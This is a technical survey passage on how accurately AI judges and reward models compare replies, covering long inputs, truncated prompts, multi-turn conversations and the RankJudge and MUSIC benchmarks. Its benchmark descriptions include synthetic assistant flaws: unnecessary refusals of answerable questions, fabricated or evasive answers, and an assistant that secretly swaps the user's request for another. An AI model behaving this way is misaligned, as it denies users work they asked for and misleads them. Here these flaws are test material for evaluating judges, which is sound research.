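d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1 do much better than chance on the pairs they answered, although they appear worse than guessing when all pairs are counted. Clef-flash left 72 pairs unanswered, and its accuracy on the rest is statistically no better than chance. Traffic limits on the service caused pplx-flash's 22 missing verdicts, so they aren't evidence about its judgement or its ability to handle long inputs.

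The accuracies on answered pairs are not directly comparable, because models with smaller context windows answered mostly shorter pairs. A fairer comparison uses the 118 pairs at 4K and 8K. Both d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1 got 84 of them right (71%), compared with 85 for Jev 1.14 and 99 for GPT-5.6 without reasoning. How well d1-ultra and Decision-1 would judge the longer pairs is largely unknown. If d1-ultra had answered every pair, its accuracy could have been between 46% and 84%.

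The missing verdicts also reveal a problem with the benchmark's length labels. The published counts put only eight of the 27 pairs over Kev-4B's limit in the 64K group, with ten in the 32K group and nine in the 16K group, although Subramanian writes that they were mostly from the 64K group. So some pairs labelled 16K are about four times that long by Kev-4B's token count. The missing verdicts from d1-ultra are consistent with this. At least 32 of its 92 were on pairs labelled 16K or shorter, because only 68 pairs have a 32K or 64K label and it got eight of those right.

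This may explain why Con-J got only 27.4% of the 16K pairs right in 2025, even though Tang and colleagues give its context window as 32K. If about half of those pairs were too long for Con-J to return a verdict, and it was as accurate on the rest as at 8K (55.0%), it would score about 27%. Other explanations are possible. Con-J also got 19.0% of the 64K pairs right, so it must have returned some verdicts on inputs beyond its window.

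A longer context window does not guarantee good verdicts. Tang and colleagues tried two standard ways to extend Con-J's window to 128K tokens, rescaling how the model represents word positions and training it on long texts. Both methods helped somewhat on long inputs but made the judge considerably worse on *RewardBench*.

The generative judges in the re-run rarely produced malformed output. Across all eleven benchmarks, invalid outputs and connection errors together affected 0.74% of calls to Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.32% to GPT-5.6 without reasoning, 0.14% to Claude Opus 5.5, and none to GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The judges' short replies left fewer opportunities for formatting mistakes than a written explanation does.

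### Complete and truncated prompts

When an input is too long, the software may cut it instead of rejecting it. The judge then returns a verdict on part of the material. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on such inputs in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, which tests 13 judges against the choices of working programmers. They used about 500 pairs from each of three settings: code completions, single-turn chats about code, and edits that a user had requested. For six judges with short input limits, they compared accuracy on prompts that fit with accuracy on prompts that had to be cut:

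| Judge | Limit in tokens | Completions: complete / cut | Chat: complete / cut | Edits: complete / cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 1 Mini (8B) | 2,048 | 42.2 / 19.0 | 29.7 / 16.3 | 36.2 / 25.7 |
| Selene 1 (70B) | 4,096 | 47.3 / 18.2 | 33.3 / 22.1 | 36.6 / 34.6 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 2,048 | 33.5 / 21.3 | 37.0 / 24.0 | 28.3 / 23.8 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 4,096 | 49.4 / 31.8 | 52.1 / 51.1 | 33.8 / 25.2 |
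| PairRM (0.4B) | 2,048 | 53.8 / 48.5 | 52.6 / 50.7 | 50.0 / 45.8 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 3,000 | 54.6 / 100.0 | 46.2 / 53.8 | 47.2 / 42.9 |

Accuracy is lower on the truncated prompts in 16 of the 18 comparisons. But the two figures in each cell come from different examples, so the longer ones may be harder to judge. Some groups are also small. The percentages imply that only 22 completion prompts exceeded 4,096 tokens, and that Selene 1 got four of them right.

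Both exceptions involve GRM-Gemma-2B, a scalar reward model. It scored 100% on cut completions, apparently across 68 pairs, but only 54.6% on complete prompts, which makes the perfect score as suspicious as a zero. The programmer preferred the second completion in every pair in this set, so a fault that made the model always favour the second completion would also produce a score of 100%.

Low scores in the table do not necessarily mean that a judge preferred the wrong code. For the first four judges, the study's figures fit the two-order rule, with invalid outputs counted as errors. Selene 1 Mini scores 19.0% on all the chat pairs, but 63.8% when Mittal and colleagues count only valid verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped. These percentages correspond to 95 correct verdicts among 149 that were valid and consistent. The other 351 pairs had an invalid verdict or one that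 changed with the order. GPT-5 mini scores 57.6% and 65.6% on the same two measures, so the gap between the two judges falls from 39 points to two.

Mittal and colleagues attribute much of the error to sensitivity to the order of the replies, but their measure does not separate verdicts that change with the order from invalid ones. Cutting a prompt could cause either. The prompts for chats and edits begin with format instructions and end with the second reply, so a cut at the start could produce malformed verdicts, while a cut at the end would leave the judge comparing a whole reply with a fragment. PairRM, which always returns a choice and is unaffected by order, loses only two to five points on cut prompts.

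Some of the cutting was probably avoidable, because the limit of 2,048 tokens was far below what Selene 1 Mini can process. Tang and colleagues ran the model on contexts of up to 128K tokens.

### How to count a missing verdict

Subramanian counts a missing verdict as an error, whereas Qian and colleagues report "parsed accuracy" for every judge, which implies that they exclude unreadable outputs. The choice matters little when nearly every output is valid, but d1-ultra gave no verdict on 38% of the long pairs. Excluding those pairs would raise its accuracy to 73.8%, slightly above the 73.0% that Claude Haiku 5.5 reached on the full set.

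The choice of pairs can also reverse a ranking. Mercury-Decide failed on 27 of the longer pairs. Jev 1.14 leads Mercury-Decide by 70.8% to 64.0% over all 243 pairs, but Mercury-Decide leads by 72.7% to 69.0% on the 216 pairs within Kev-4B's limit.

Accuracy on valid verdicts is the better measure of judgement, provided that the share of valid verdicts is reported beside it and all judges are scored on the same pairs. Otherwise a judge's score can rise because it returned no valid verdict on the hard pairs.

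When verdicts serve as a training signal, missing ones have to count, because the training system needs some result for every comparison. Counting them as errors is cautious, since a system that flipped a coin whenever d1-ultra returned nothing would be right on about 65% of the pairs instead of 45.9%. A wrong verdict also does more damage than a missing one, because it rewards the worse reply, while a developer can retry or discard a pair without a verdict. Of the two judges that each got 48 out of 100 pairs right, one would supply 12 wrong labels and the other 52.

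Discarding pairs that receive no verdict skews the training data when these failures depend on conversation length. If a judge returns no verdict on most long conversations, the remaining data will consist mainly of short ones, and the trained model will get little feedback on how to behave late in a conversation.

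## Choosing the better last reply as the number of turns grows

Long-RewardBench consists mostly of documents, but in May 2025 Ramnath and colleagues tested judges on conversations with at least four turns and on the subset with at least seven. Three scalar reward models were about as accurate on the longer conversations as on the full set. GPT-4o, prompted as a pairwise judge, did worse on the longer conversations in one dataset, equally well in another, and better in a third.

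### The conversations and the judges

Ramnath and colleagues looked for real conversations that had two candidate last replies, with the better one labeled, and that the judges were unlikely to have seen in training. They chose Anthropic's helpfulness data and two other public collections of preference pairs, WildFeedback and Nectar. Anthropic's data is split into a training set and a much smaller test set.

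| Dataset | Pairs with 4 or more turns | Pairs with 7 or more turns | Share with 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, training part | 8,210 | 548 | 7% |
| Anthropic, test part | 460 | too few to report | – |
| WildFeedback | 4,684 | 1,867 | 40% |
| Nectar | 6,531 | 335 | 5% |

The researchers removed pairs with two identical replies and conversations with two user messages in a row. Nectar partly reuses Anthropic's conversations, so they also removed the pairs that appear in both. From WildFeedback they kept only conversations in which every message is shorter than 300 words. A seven-turn WildFeedback conversation therefore has fewer than 3,900 words before the candidate replies, so its context is fairly short despite the many turns.

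The main judge was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It gave only a verdict under one prompt and a verdict with an explanation under another, and the two-order rule applied to both. The scalar models came from the top of the *RewardBench* leaderboard: Skywork-Reward (8 billion parameters), QRM (27 billion) and INF-ORM (70 billion). All four models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer judges.

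| Accuracy at 4+ turns / 7+ turns | Anthropic, training part | WildFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 57.6 / 53.3 | 75.1 / 75.0 | 75.8 / 79.7 |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 57.8 / 55.3 | 75.0 / 74.5 | 75.9 / 81.8 |
| Skywork-Reward | 65.8 / 65.7 | 78.7 / 78.8 | 72.1 / 70.7 |
| QRM | 64.8 / 63.3 | 72.3 / 72.6 | 75.0 / 74.9 |
| INF-ORM | 67.4 / 66.1 | 84.1 / 84.3 | 77.7 / 77.6 |

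None of the scalar models moves by more than 1.5 points on any dataset. Their steadiness does not come from skipping difficult inputs. When a conversation was too long for the available computer memory, the researchers counted the pair as an error, which would lower accuracy most on long conversations. (The two-order rule applies only to GPT-4o, so its gap to the scalar models is partly a matter of scoring.)

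### Removing the overlap between the two sets

Every conversation with seven or more turns also belongs to the set with four or more. The comparison above therefore sets the long conversations against a mixture that includes them, which hides part of any difference. With the sizes of both sets, one can work out the accuracy on conversations with four to six turns:

acc(4–6) = (n4 × a4 − n7 × a7) / (n4 − n7)

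Here n4 and a4 are the number of pairs and the accuracy at four or more turns, and n7 and a7 are the same for seven or more. On Anthropic's training split, GPT-4o with the verdict-only prompt got about 4,729 of the 8,210 pairs with four or more turns right, including about 292 of the 548 with seven or more. That leaves about 4,437 correct verdicts on the 7,662 pairs with four to six turns, or 57.9%.

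| Accuracy at 4–6 turns, and change at 7+ | Anthropic, training part | WildFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 57.9 (−4.6) | 75.2 (−0.2) | 75.6 (+4.1) |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 58.0 (−2.7) | 75.3 (−0.8) | 75.6 (+6.2) |
| Skywork-Reward | 65.8 (−0.1) | 78.6 (+0.2) | 72.2 (−1.5) |
| QRM | 64.9 (−1.6) | 72.1 (+0.5) | 75.0 (−0.1) |
| INF-ORM | 67.5 (−1.4) | 84.0 (+0.3) | 77.7 (−0.1) |

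The correction is small. Subtracting a7 from both sides of the formula shows that the correction multiplies each published difference by n4 / (n4 − n7). This factor is 1.07 for Anthropic's data and 1.05 for Nectar, where long conversations are rare. It is 1.66 for WildFeedback, but the published differences there are close to zero.

Sampling error matters more. The 95% margin of error on each change is about 4 to 5 points for Anthropic's data and Nectar, and 2 to 3 points for WildFeedback. GPT-4o's loss of 4.6 points on Anthropic's data has an interval of 0.3 to 8.9 points, which barely excludes zero. With the explanation prompt, the loss on the same pairs is 2.7 points and could easily be due to chance. The clearest change in the table is GPT-4o's gain of 6.2 points on Nectar, with an interval of 2 to 10.5 points.

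Results also vary somewhat between runs of the same prompt. Ramnath and colleagues ran one of their GPT-4o prompts twice on the 460 Anthropic test pairs and got 59.8%, then 58%.

WildFeedback provides the best evidence because it has 1,867 long pairs. The interval for GPT-4o's change in accuracy on WildFeedback runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 2.4, so a large effect is unlikely. But "long" here means only seven or more turns, and the comparison gives no separate figure for conversations of, say, 20 turns. It also leaves out conversations with one to three turns, so it could miss a loss that occurs before the fourth turn.

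### Judging with dialog acts and maxims

Ramnath and colleagues expected long conversations to be hard because users keep changing what they are doing. They used GPT-4o to label each message with its dialog acts, the linguists' term for what an utterance does, such as asking, thanking or giving feedback. The users' dialog acts changed from one message to the next about 73% of the time. In the dinner conversation, the user might ask for a recipe, correct a mistake and then say thank you, and each message would need a different kind of reply.

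The researchers turned this into a judging method called AMULET. One prompt has GPT-4o label the dialog acts of every message before it chooses a reply. A second prompt has it compare the replies on twelve maxims based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, which include being truthful, informative, relevant and clear. The two prompts can also form a jury. If the dialog-act prompt picks the same reply regardless of which is shown first, the jury uses that choice. Otherwise, the maxim prompt decides. If the maxim prompt's choice also changes with the order, a third judge, such as a scalar reward model, can decide.

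| Accuracy at 4+ turns / 7+ turns | Anthropic, training part | WildFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialog-act prompt | 60.2 / 58.8 | 72.7 / 72.8 | 76.9 / 79.1 |
| Maxim prompt | 50.9 / 45.8 | 62.2 / 60.6 | 69.9 / 76.7 |
| Both prompts, then INF-ORM | 68.7 / 67.0 | 84.2 / 85.0 | 83.1 / 86.9 |

On Anthropic's data, the dialog-act prompt is more accurate than the plain verdict-only prompt by 2.6 points at four or more turns and by 5.5 points at seven or more. On the long conversations from WildFeedback and Nectar, it is slightly less accurate than the plain prompt, so the analysis doesn't consistently help most in long conversations. The jury with INF-ORM does well throughout and has the highest accuracy at seven or more turns on all three datasets.

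With all four prompts, GPT-4o is less accurate on long conversations than on short ones in Anthropic's dataset, but more accurate on long ones in Nectar. The four results are not independent, because the prompts share a model and a set of pairs. But if seven turns were too many for GPT-4o to follow, its accuracy should fall on Nectar as well. The long pairs in the two datasets, or their labels, probably differ in something besides the number of turns.

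### Equally good replies

Suppose the dinner conversation ends with the user writing "Thanks, that's everything!" The two candidate replies are "You're welcome, enjoy the noodles!" and "Happy to help, have a lovely dinner!" In a dataset without ties, one of them is labeled better, and a judge can match that label only by luck.

Ramnath and colleagues found a notable number of such pairs when they inspected the cases that their methods got wrong or could not decide. In some pairs the replies meant the same thing, and in others they were different but equally plausible. When cleaning the data, they had removed only replies that matched word for word. They don't report how many equal pairs remain, but they recommend removing them from future datasets or letting annotators record a tie.

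Pairs of equally good replies limit the accuracy that can be measured, and the limit depends on the kind of judge. Let e be the share of equal pairs and a the judge's accuracy on the rest. A scalar model gets about half of the equal pairs right, so its accuracy is about (1 − e) × a + e/2. A pairwise judge that picks whichever reply comes first when the two are equal gets none of these pairs right under the two-order rule, so its accuracy is (1 − e) × a. If 30% of pairs were equal and the judge got all the others right, a scalar model would score about 85% and this kind of pairwise judge would score 70%.

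A change in the share of equal pairs can therefore look like a loss of skill. If a scalar model and a pairwise judge are both right on 75% of the unequal pairs, and the share of equal pairs rises from 30% to 36% in longer conversations, the scalar model's accuracy falls from 67.5% to 66.0% and the pairwise judge's from 52.5% to 48.0%. These losses of 1.5 and 4.5 points are similar to those on Anthropic's data, where the scalar models lost between 0.1 and 1.6 points and GPT-4o lost 4.6. The 30% and 36% are invented, and the study has no count of equal pairs at each length, so the similarity does not show that a change in their share caused the losses. But GPT-4o could have lost those points without becoming any worse at recognising a better reply.

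The share of pairs with equally good replies could rise or fall as conversations grow. Late messages may include more thanks and goodbyes, and replies to these differ little in quality. But a user who has already mentioned an allergy and a budget has given the assistant more ways to be clearly wrong, which makes some late pairs easier to label.

### Why accuracy on Anthropic's data is low

Conversation length alone doesn't seem to explain GPT-4o's low score of 57.6% on Anthropic's data, since the same judge scores about 75% on WildFeedback and Nectar with the same minimum of four turns. Other judges also score low on Anthropic's data. On the Anthropic test pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.3% and Qwen2.5-32B 54.8%, compared with 55.7% for GPT-4o.

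The way Anthropic collected the labels explains much of this. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues report that crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each turn, the crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies and continued the conversation from it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method, describes continuing from the chosen reply as the traditional practice when labellers compare replies at every turn.

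Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have removed some of the equal pairs. But they selected crowdworkers by the quality of their writing and did not filter them by how often their labels agreed with other people's. Anthropic researchers who labelled about 320 test examples agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was unusually hard, so agreement on the full data may be somewhat higher. Even so, a judge with the researchers' standards might score below 70%, whatever the length of the conversation.

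GPT-4o's comparison of the replies on the twelve maxims also suggests that the Anthropic data contains bad labels. The reply labeled worse satisfied more maxims in 18.6% of the Anthropic training pairs, compared with 9.0% for WildFeedback and 6.2% for Nectar. This is only a rough sign, because GPT-4o may judge the replies differently from the crowdworkers.

A length effect can only be shown by comparing short and long conversations within the same data. Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 with their own scalar reward models, which they call preference models. The models were somewhat more accurate on the first exchange, and accuracy was nearly constant after that, though the paper shows this only as a curve, without figures in the text. The models were trained on the same kind of data, so the result may not hold for judges that were not. But it fits the small changes that the three scalar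 models from 2024 showed between conversations of four to six turns and those of seven or more.

A conversation typically contains about four labelled comparisons, so one long conversation can supply several of the test pairs. Those pairs share a topic and a labeller, so the true margin of error on GPT-4o's 4.6-point loss is probably wider than the calculation above suggests. Always continuing from the preferred reply also tends to steer conversations in a helpful direction. Bai and colleagues found that their models were less accurate when both replies scored highly, so late replies may be harder to tell apart if they are better on average.

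### Judges trained on conversations

The scalar models in these tests learned mainly from general preference data. *MUSIC* (2025), which proposes a way to train reward models for multi-turn conversations, reports that multi-turn pairs in existing datasets often differ only in the final turn, so models learn little from them about what happens across turns.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, trained a judge called MTDEval specifically for dialogue. They collected about 11,000 pairs of conversations with two to ten turns. Five language models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, voted on which conversation in each pair was better. MTDEval takes an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, leaves it unchanged, and adds a small network that outputs a quality score f for each conversation. The probability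 that conversation B is better than A is

P(B better) = Φ((f(B) − f(A)) / (√2 × σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the uncertainty about each conversation's quality. This plays the same role as the Bradley-Terry formula but uses a different curve.

The five judges often disagree, so the training also estimates how reliable each one is. Suppose MTDEval gives A and B equal chances of being better, a judge that is right 90% of the time votes for A, and a judge that is right 60% of the time votes for B. The probability that A is better is then (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or 86%. Training adjusts the scores and reliabilities together to make the observed votes as probable as possible.

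The researchers tested MTDEval against human votes on MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena (a site where visitors compare two chatbots), and Daily-MTD, their own set of everyday conversations with two to ten turns. For Daily-MTD, ten students each chatted with two chatbots, and five researchers set the labels by majority vote.

| Judge | MT-Bench, ties excluded | Chatbot Arena, ties excluded | Daily-MTD, ties excluded | Daily-MTD, ties included |
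|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTDEval (8B) | 91.9 | 81.3 | 81.9 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.2 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 68.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.6 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 66.3 |
| Grok-3 | 91.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 79.5 | 78.2 | 64.9 |

MTDEval performs about as well as much larger models from 2024 and early 2025. But these results pool all conversations from two to ten turns, so they cannot show whether any judge gets worse as conversations grow longer. Every judge in the table scores 10 to 12 points lower on Daily-MTD than on the two-turn questions of MT-Bench. It is doubtful that length explains the gap, because the judges score about the same on Daily-MTD as on Chatbot Arena, which Ramnath and colleagues class with datasets of one or two turns. Daily-MTD also compares complete conversations instead of two last replies to the same history.

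The last two columns show that including near-equal pairs lowers accuracy by 13 to 17 points. This is partly because the judge then has three answers to choose from.

In *InterMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained judge models on human preferences from the first few turns of conversations that mix text and images, then tested them on the turns that followed. Training on more turns made the judges more accurate on later ones, but the benefit shrank as the test turns moved further away. The researchers suggest that early turns lose relevance and that users' preferences shift. They plot the results by turn but don't state the accuracies in the text.

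Chen and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and a Claude model with reasoning, on pairs of single-turn replies. Their average accuracy was between 50% and 54%, hardly better than guessing. With accuracy already that close to chance, a decline in longer conversations would be hard to detect.

### Related measurements from 2026

Most of the newer work on judges in long conversations does not measure accuracy by turn count. *PRMB* (2026), a reward-model benchmark built from multi-session counselling dialogues, describes preferences over long interactions as largely underexplored.

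In *TurnWise* (2026), GPT-4.1 judges final replies, and the win rates of the tested models fall as conversations get longer. One model, trained without multi-turn preference data, wins 37.4% of its comparisons on average. If the judge guessed more often in long conversations, this figure would move up towards 50%, so random judging errors are unlikely to explain the decline. Training the models on multi-turn data makes the decline less steep, which suggests that much of it comes from the replies rather than the judge.

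Judges can also agree without being right. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) used three judges on tasks of 12 to 76 turns, and any two of them gave the same answer on 94.1% of 77,481 individual decisions. That agreement rules out widespread random guessing, but judges that make the same mistakes would agree just as often.

Comparing a judge with a person is more informative, though such checks tend to be small. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), GPT-5 judged the quality of replies in multi-turn chats, and one author agreed with it in 74 of 80 cases (95% interval about 85% to 97%). Eighty cases are too few to show how agreement changes from turn to turn.

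*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) varies the number of turns, but it measures self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, not accuracy. Eight models judged medical conversations with two, four, six or eight visible turns. They favoured their own answers at every length, and the differences between lengths could be due to chance (p = 0.17). A judge with a constant bias could still become less accurate for other reasons, such as missing an allergy mentioned in turn 2.

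## Judging whole conversations and finding the faulty turn

A judge comparing two last replies to the same history can treat that history as background, but two complete conversations have no shared background. In the dinner example, the user might respond to the satay suggestion in turn 4 by asking what else could harm her son. With the assistant that avoids nuts, she might move on to desserts. The two conversations then contain different questions from turn 5 onwards, and a good answer to an easy question may look better than a fair answer to a hard one.

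When a judge compares two ten-turn conversations, the deciding fault may be in any of 20 replies, whereas a last-reply comparison has only two candidates. If both conversations have faults, the judge must also weigh them against each other. One might contain a dangerous suggestion that the assistant corrected, for example, and the other three vague answers. Labels for such comparisons are hard to get, so some researchers have planted a known fault, and others have used a stronger model's verdict as the label.

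### Conversations with one planted flaw

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, planted the faults. (Three different researchers named Tang led this study, Long-RewardBench and MTDEval.) Each item in their benchmark is a pair of conversations about the same document, which may be a computer-science paper, a piece of biomedical research or a company's annual report. Exactly one reply in one of the conversations has a flaw, and it belongs to one of seven types:

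| Flaw | What the assistant does | Pairs in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary refusal | Claims not to know something that the document answers | 140 |
| Evasion | Gives plausible details but avoids the central question | 108 |
| Fabricated answer | Invents an answer that the document does not contain | 104 |
| No clarification | Picks one meaning of an ambiguous question without asking | 103 |
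| Self-contradiction | Subtly contradicts its own earlier, correct claim | 88 |
| Forgotten instruction | Breaks a rule that the user set early on | 79 |
| Disorganised answer | Buries the right answer in a muddled paragraph | 30 |

The researchers had GPT-5.5 write the good and flawed conversations separately. If they had copied a good conversation and damaged one reply, a judge could have found the flaw by looking for the only difference. The two conversations contain different questions but the same kind of challenge. If the flaw is a fabricated answer, the user in the good conversation also asks something that the document cannot answer, and the assistant admits it. The flawed reply had to match the other replies in tone and length.

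GPT-5.5 wrote 1,200 pairs and then checked them, knowing which flaw each should contain. It rejected pairs in which the flaw was missing, appeared in the wrong turn or came with a second flaw, and pairs in which any other reply made a claim the document did not support. That left 821. The researchers then dropped 118 pairs on which all 21 judges had the same result, 17 that failed a manual check, and the 34 hardest of the rest, which they suspected were mislabeled. The final set has 652 pairs.

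### One item under the joint criterion

The judge receives both conversations and definitions of the seven flaws, and the prompt states that the worse conversation has exactly one bad reply. The judge must name the better conversation (y), the number of the faulty turn (r) and the type of flaw (t). It gets credit only if all three match the planted answer:

credit = 1 if y, r and t are all correct, and 0 otherwise

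For three-turn conversations, a judge that guesses at random gets credit with probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/7, or about 2.4%, far below the 50% it would get in an ordinary comparison.

One pair of conversations is about a paper on MCL-GAN, a method that trains an image generator using several networks called discriminators. Indicator variables determine which discriminators handle each image. In turn 2 of both conversations, the user asks whether the system learns these variables. According to the paper, they play no part in backpropagation, the step that adjusts the networks during training. The assistant in conversation B explains this. The assistant in conversation A correctly describes how the method sets the variables, but then claims that the material is not enough to tell whether backpropagation includes them. The other replies in both conversations are sound.

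| | Better conversation | Faulty turn | Flaw | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted answer | B | 2 | Unnecessary refusal | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | B | 2 | Unnecessary refusal | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | B | 2 | Evasion | 0 |

The small open model gpt-oss-20b gets no credit, although it found the flaw. Its explanation noted that the assistant expressed uncertainty about something the document makes clear. It only used a different name for the flaw, and even Tang and colleagues call its reading defensible. Both judges would have given the correct preference label to a developer collecting data to train a reward model.

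### Correct verdicts and correct explanations

Tang and colleagues do not report how often the judges picked the better conversation across the whole set. They break down all 21 answers for only one pair, which concerns a 2010 annual report by the agricultural company Monsanto. Seventeen judges (81%) picked the better conversation, but only 13 (62%) got full credit. The other four correctly rejected the worse conversation but blamed the wrong turn in it. All 21 judges named the correct flaw, evasion, so none lost credit for that. The gap between the two accuracies may be quite different on other pairs.

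The same breakdown shows why accuracy on the faulty turn means little by itself. Judges name a turn in the conversation they reject. GPT-5.5 rejected the wrong conversation and named turn 2, which was a sound reply. This still counts as the correct turn because the planted flaw is in turn 2 of the other conversation.

For the full set, the researchers rated judges and pairs on a common Elo scale, the kind used for chess players. A judge "beats" a pair by earning full credit on it, with probability

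P(full credit) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of pair − rating of judge) / 400))

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rating (1959), followed by GPT-5.5 (1867), and gpt-oss-20b has the lowest (762). When the researchers required judges to identify only the right conversation and turn, and not the type of flaw, the ratings moved closer together but the order of the judges hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.968).

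### Hard flaws and the default answer

The pairs also have ratings, so one can estimate how a judge does on a typical pair of each kind. The median rating is 1525 for missing clarifications, 1475 for disorganised answers, and 849 for both unnecessary refusals and fabricated answers. Putting these medians into the formula gives the following chances of full credit:

| Judge (rating) | No clarification | Disorganised answer | Refusal or fabrication |
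|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (1959) | 92% | 94% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (1510) | 48% | 55% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (1342) | 26% | 32% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-20b (762) | 1% | 2% | 38% |

These estimates are rough because the formula assumes that a pair is equally hard for all judges with the same rating, but the differences between flaws are still large. A judge can recognise a refusal immediately and check a fabricated answer against the document. A reply that should have been a clarifying question may contain nothing false, so the judge must realise that the user's question had two meanings. In one pair where the flaw is disorganisation, both assistants make the same corrections to a user's mistaken account of a paper, but the better one begins with the main correction and the other with a learning rate.

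Some of the difficulty probably comes from the labels. Missing clarifications account for 11 of the 17 pairs that failed the manual check and 23 of the 34 that the researchers removed as the hardest. It is often debatable whether a question was ambiguous enough for the assistant to ask for clarification. The evidence on disorganised answers is limited because GPT-5.5 rejected 130 of the 174 such pairs it had written when it checked whether they followed the plan. It rejected most of them because the "disorganised" reply was too clear.

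The lowest-ranked judges default to evasion, even though the prompt warns against defaulting to the most common or obvious category. They choose it up to 41.6 percentage points more often than it occurs. Evasion makes up about 17% of the final pairs, so the judge with the largest excess names it about 58% of the time. Missing clarifications make up 16% of the pairs, but the weakest judges name them about 15 points less often than that, which is almost never. Gemini 3.1 Pro names every type within two points of how often it occurs.

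This default makes some correct answers uninformative. For example, the flaw in the Monsanto pair really was evasion, and gpt-oss-20b got full credit while GPT-5.5 did not. Tang and colleagues conclude from the pattern of confusions that the weakest judges differ from the strongest mainly in how well they tell the categories apart, and less in how well they detect that something went wrong. If so, the weak judges would be more useful for collecting preferences than their ratings suggest. Measuring the judges' accuracy on the verdict alone would settle whether this is true.

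Claude Opus 4.7 ranks eleventh, below the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. It averaged 549 tokens per judgement, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the researchers suspect that it thinks too little. Four rewritten prompts, including one with a list of diagnostic questions, did not raise it to the level of the older Opus 4.6. But its rank also depends on which model wrote the conversations. When the researchers had Opus 4.7 write a smaller set of pairs, it rose to third place and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh. Gemini came first on both sets, and the other judges kept almost the same order.

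### How far the results apply to long conversations

RankJudge does not report accuracy by the position of the faulty turn or by the number of turns, so it cannot show whether judges miss early faults more often than late ones. Its conversations also seem short. The MCL-GAN pair has three turns, and GPT-5.5 was told to keep each reply to two to five sentences. The researchers also trained a small judge of their own and capped its input, including the document, at 8,192 tokens.

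Only two of the seven flaws, self-contradictions and forgotten instructions, by definition require the judge to connect one turn with another. They make up 167 of the 652 pairs, or 26%. A judge can often find the other flaws by comparing a single exchange with the document. Because each pair contains only one flaw, the judge never has to weigh a fault in one turn against a fault in another. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a judge notices one subtly bad reply among several good ones.

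The labels are good but not perfect. The researchers examined 120 pairs themselves and found problems in 17, or 14% (95% interval 9% to 22%). At that rate, the 583 unexamined pairs would include about 83 with problems. Removing the hardest 34 pairs would leave at least 49 of those, about 8% of the final set. This estimate may be too high because the 120 pairs may not have been chosen at random. The main text describes them as a random sample, but an appendix describes annotators working through suspicious pairs. Also, in some problem pairs only the type of flaw is debatable, and the label for the better conversation still holds.

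Tang and colleagues also trained copies of a small model on pairs of different difficulty, and they present the results as further evidence of bad labels. Training on the easiest three-fifths of the pairs produced more than twice the joint accuracy of training on the hardest fifth. Bad labels among the hardest pairs could explain this, but hard examples may also be more difficult to learn from even when their labels are accurate.

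### Training on differences across several turns

Judges may be poor at comparing conversations because few have been trained to do it. *MUSIC* attributes this to training pairs that differ only in the last reply, and it introduces pairs that differ throughout. To create them, Gemini 1.5 Pro played both user and assistant, continuing from the opening turns of an existing conversation for up to five more turns. In the good version the assistant answered the user's messages, while in the bad version it secretly replaced each message with a related request and gave a good answer to that. For example, if the user asked for a nut-free noodle sauce, the assistant might offer an excellent nut-free salad dressing.

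The researchers trained two scalar reward models from Gemma-2-9B, an open model, one on about 73,000 ordinary preference pairs and the other on the same pairs plus 31,000 new ones. In the test, an assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns, and the reward model picked the one to continue from. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the finished conversations in both orders. It favored those steered by the reward model trained on the extra pairs, both for prompts from Anthropic's data and for prompts from UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks. This preference was generally stronger when there were more candidates.

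The result supports the claim that the new pairs help a reward model make turn-by-turn choices that lead to conversations Gemini 1.5 Pro prefers. The paper describes the result more broadly, as better agreement with "advanced proprietary LLM judges", but Gemini was the only judge, and the test did not measure how often it and the reward model agree about the same pair. The reward model also never had to compare different histories, because all its candidates at each turn followed the same one, as in a test of last replies.

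More varied data may explain part of the gain. Both models trained on 160,000 pairs in total (2,500 steps of 64), so the first went through its data about 2.2 times and the second, which had more distinct examples, about 1.5 times. The study included no comparison model trained on 31,000 additional ordinary pairs to test this. Accuracy also rose from 85.7% to 87.2% on *RewardBench*, where most conversations have a single turn, with the largest gain in reasoning (78.6% to 82.5%). The researchers had not expected this gain and suggest that coherent dialogues may teach a model to assess reasoning. The gain could also mean that the new pairs help for reasons unrelated to turns.

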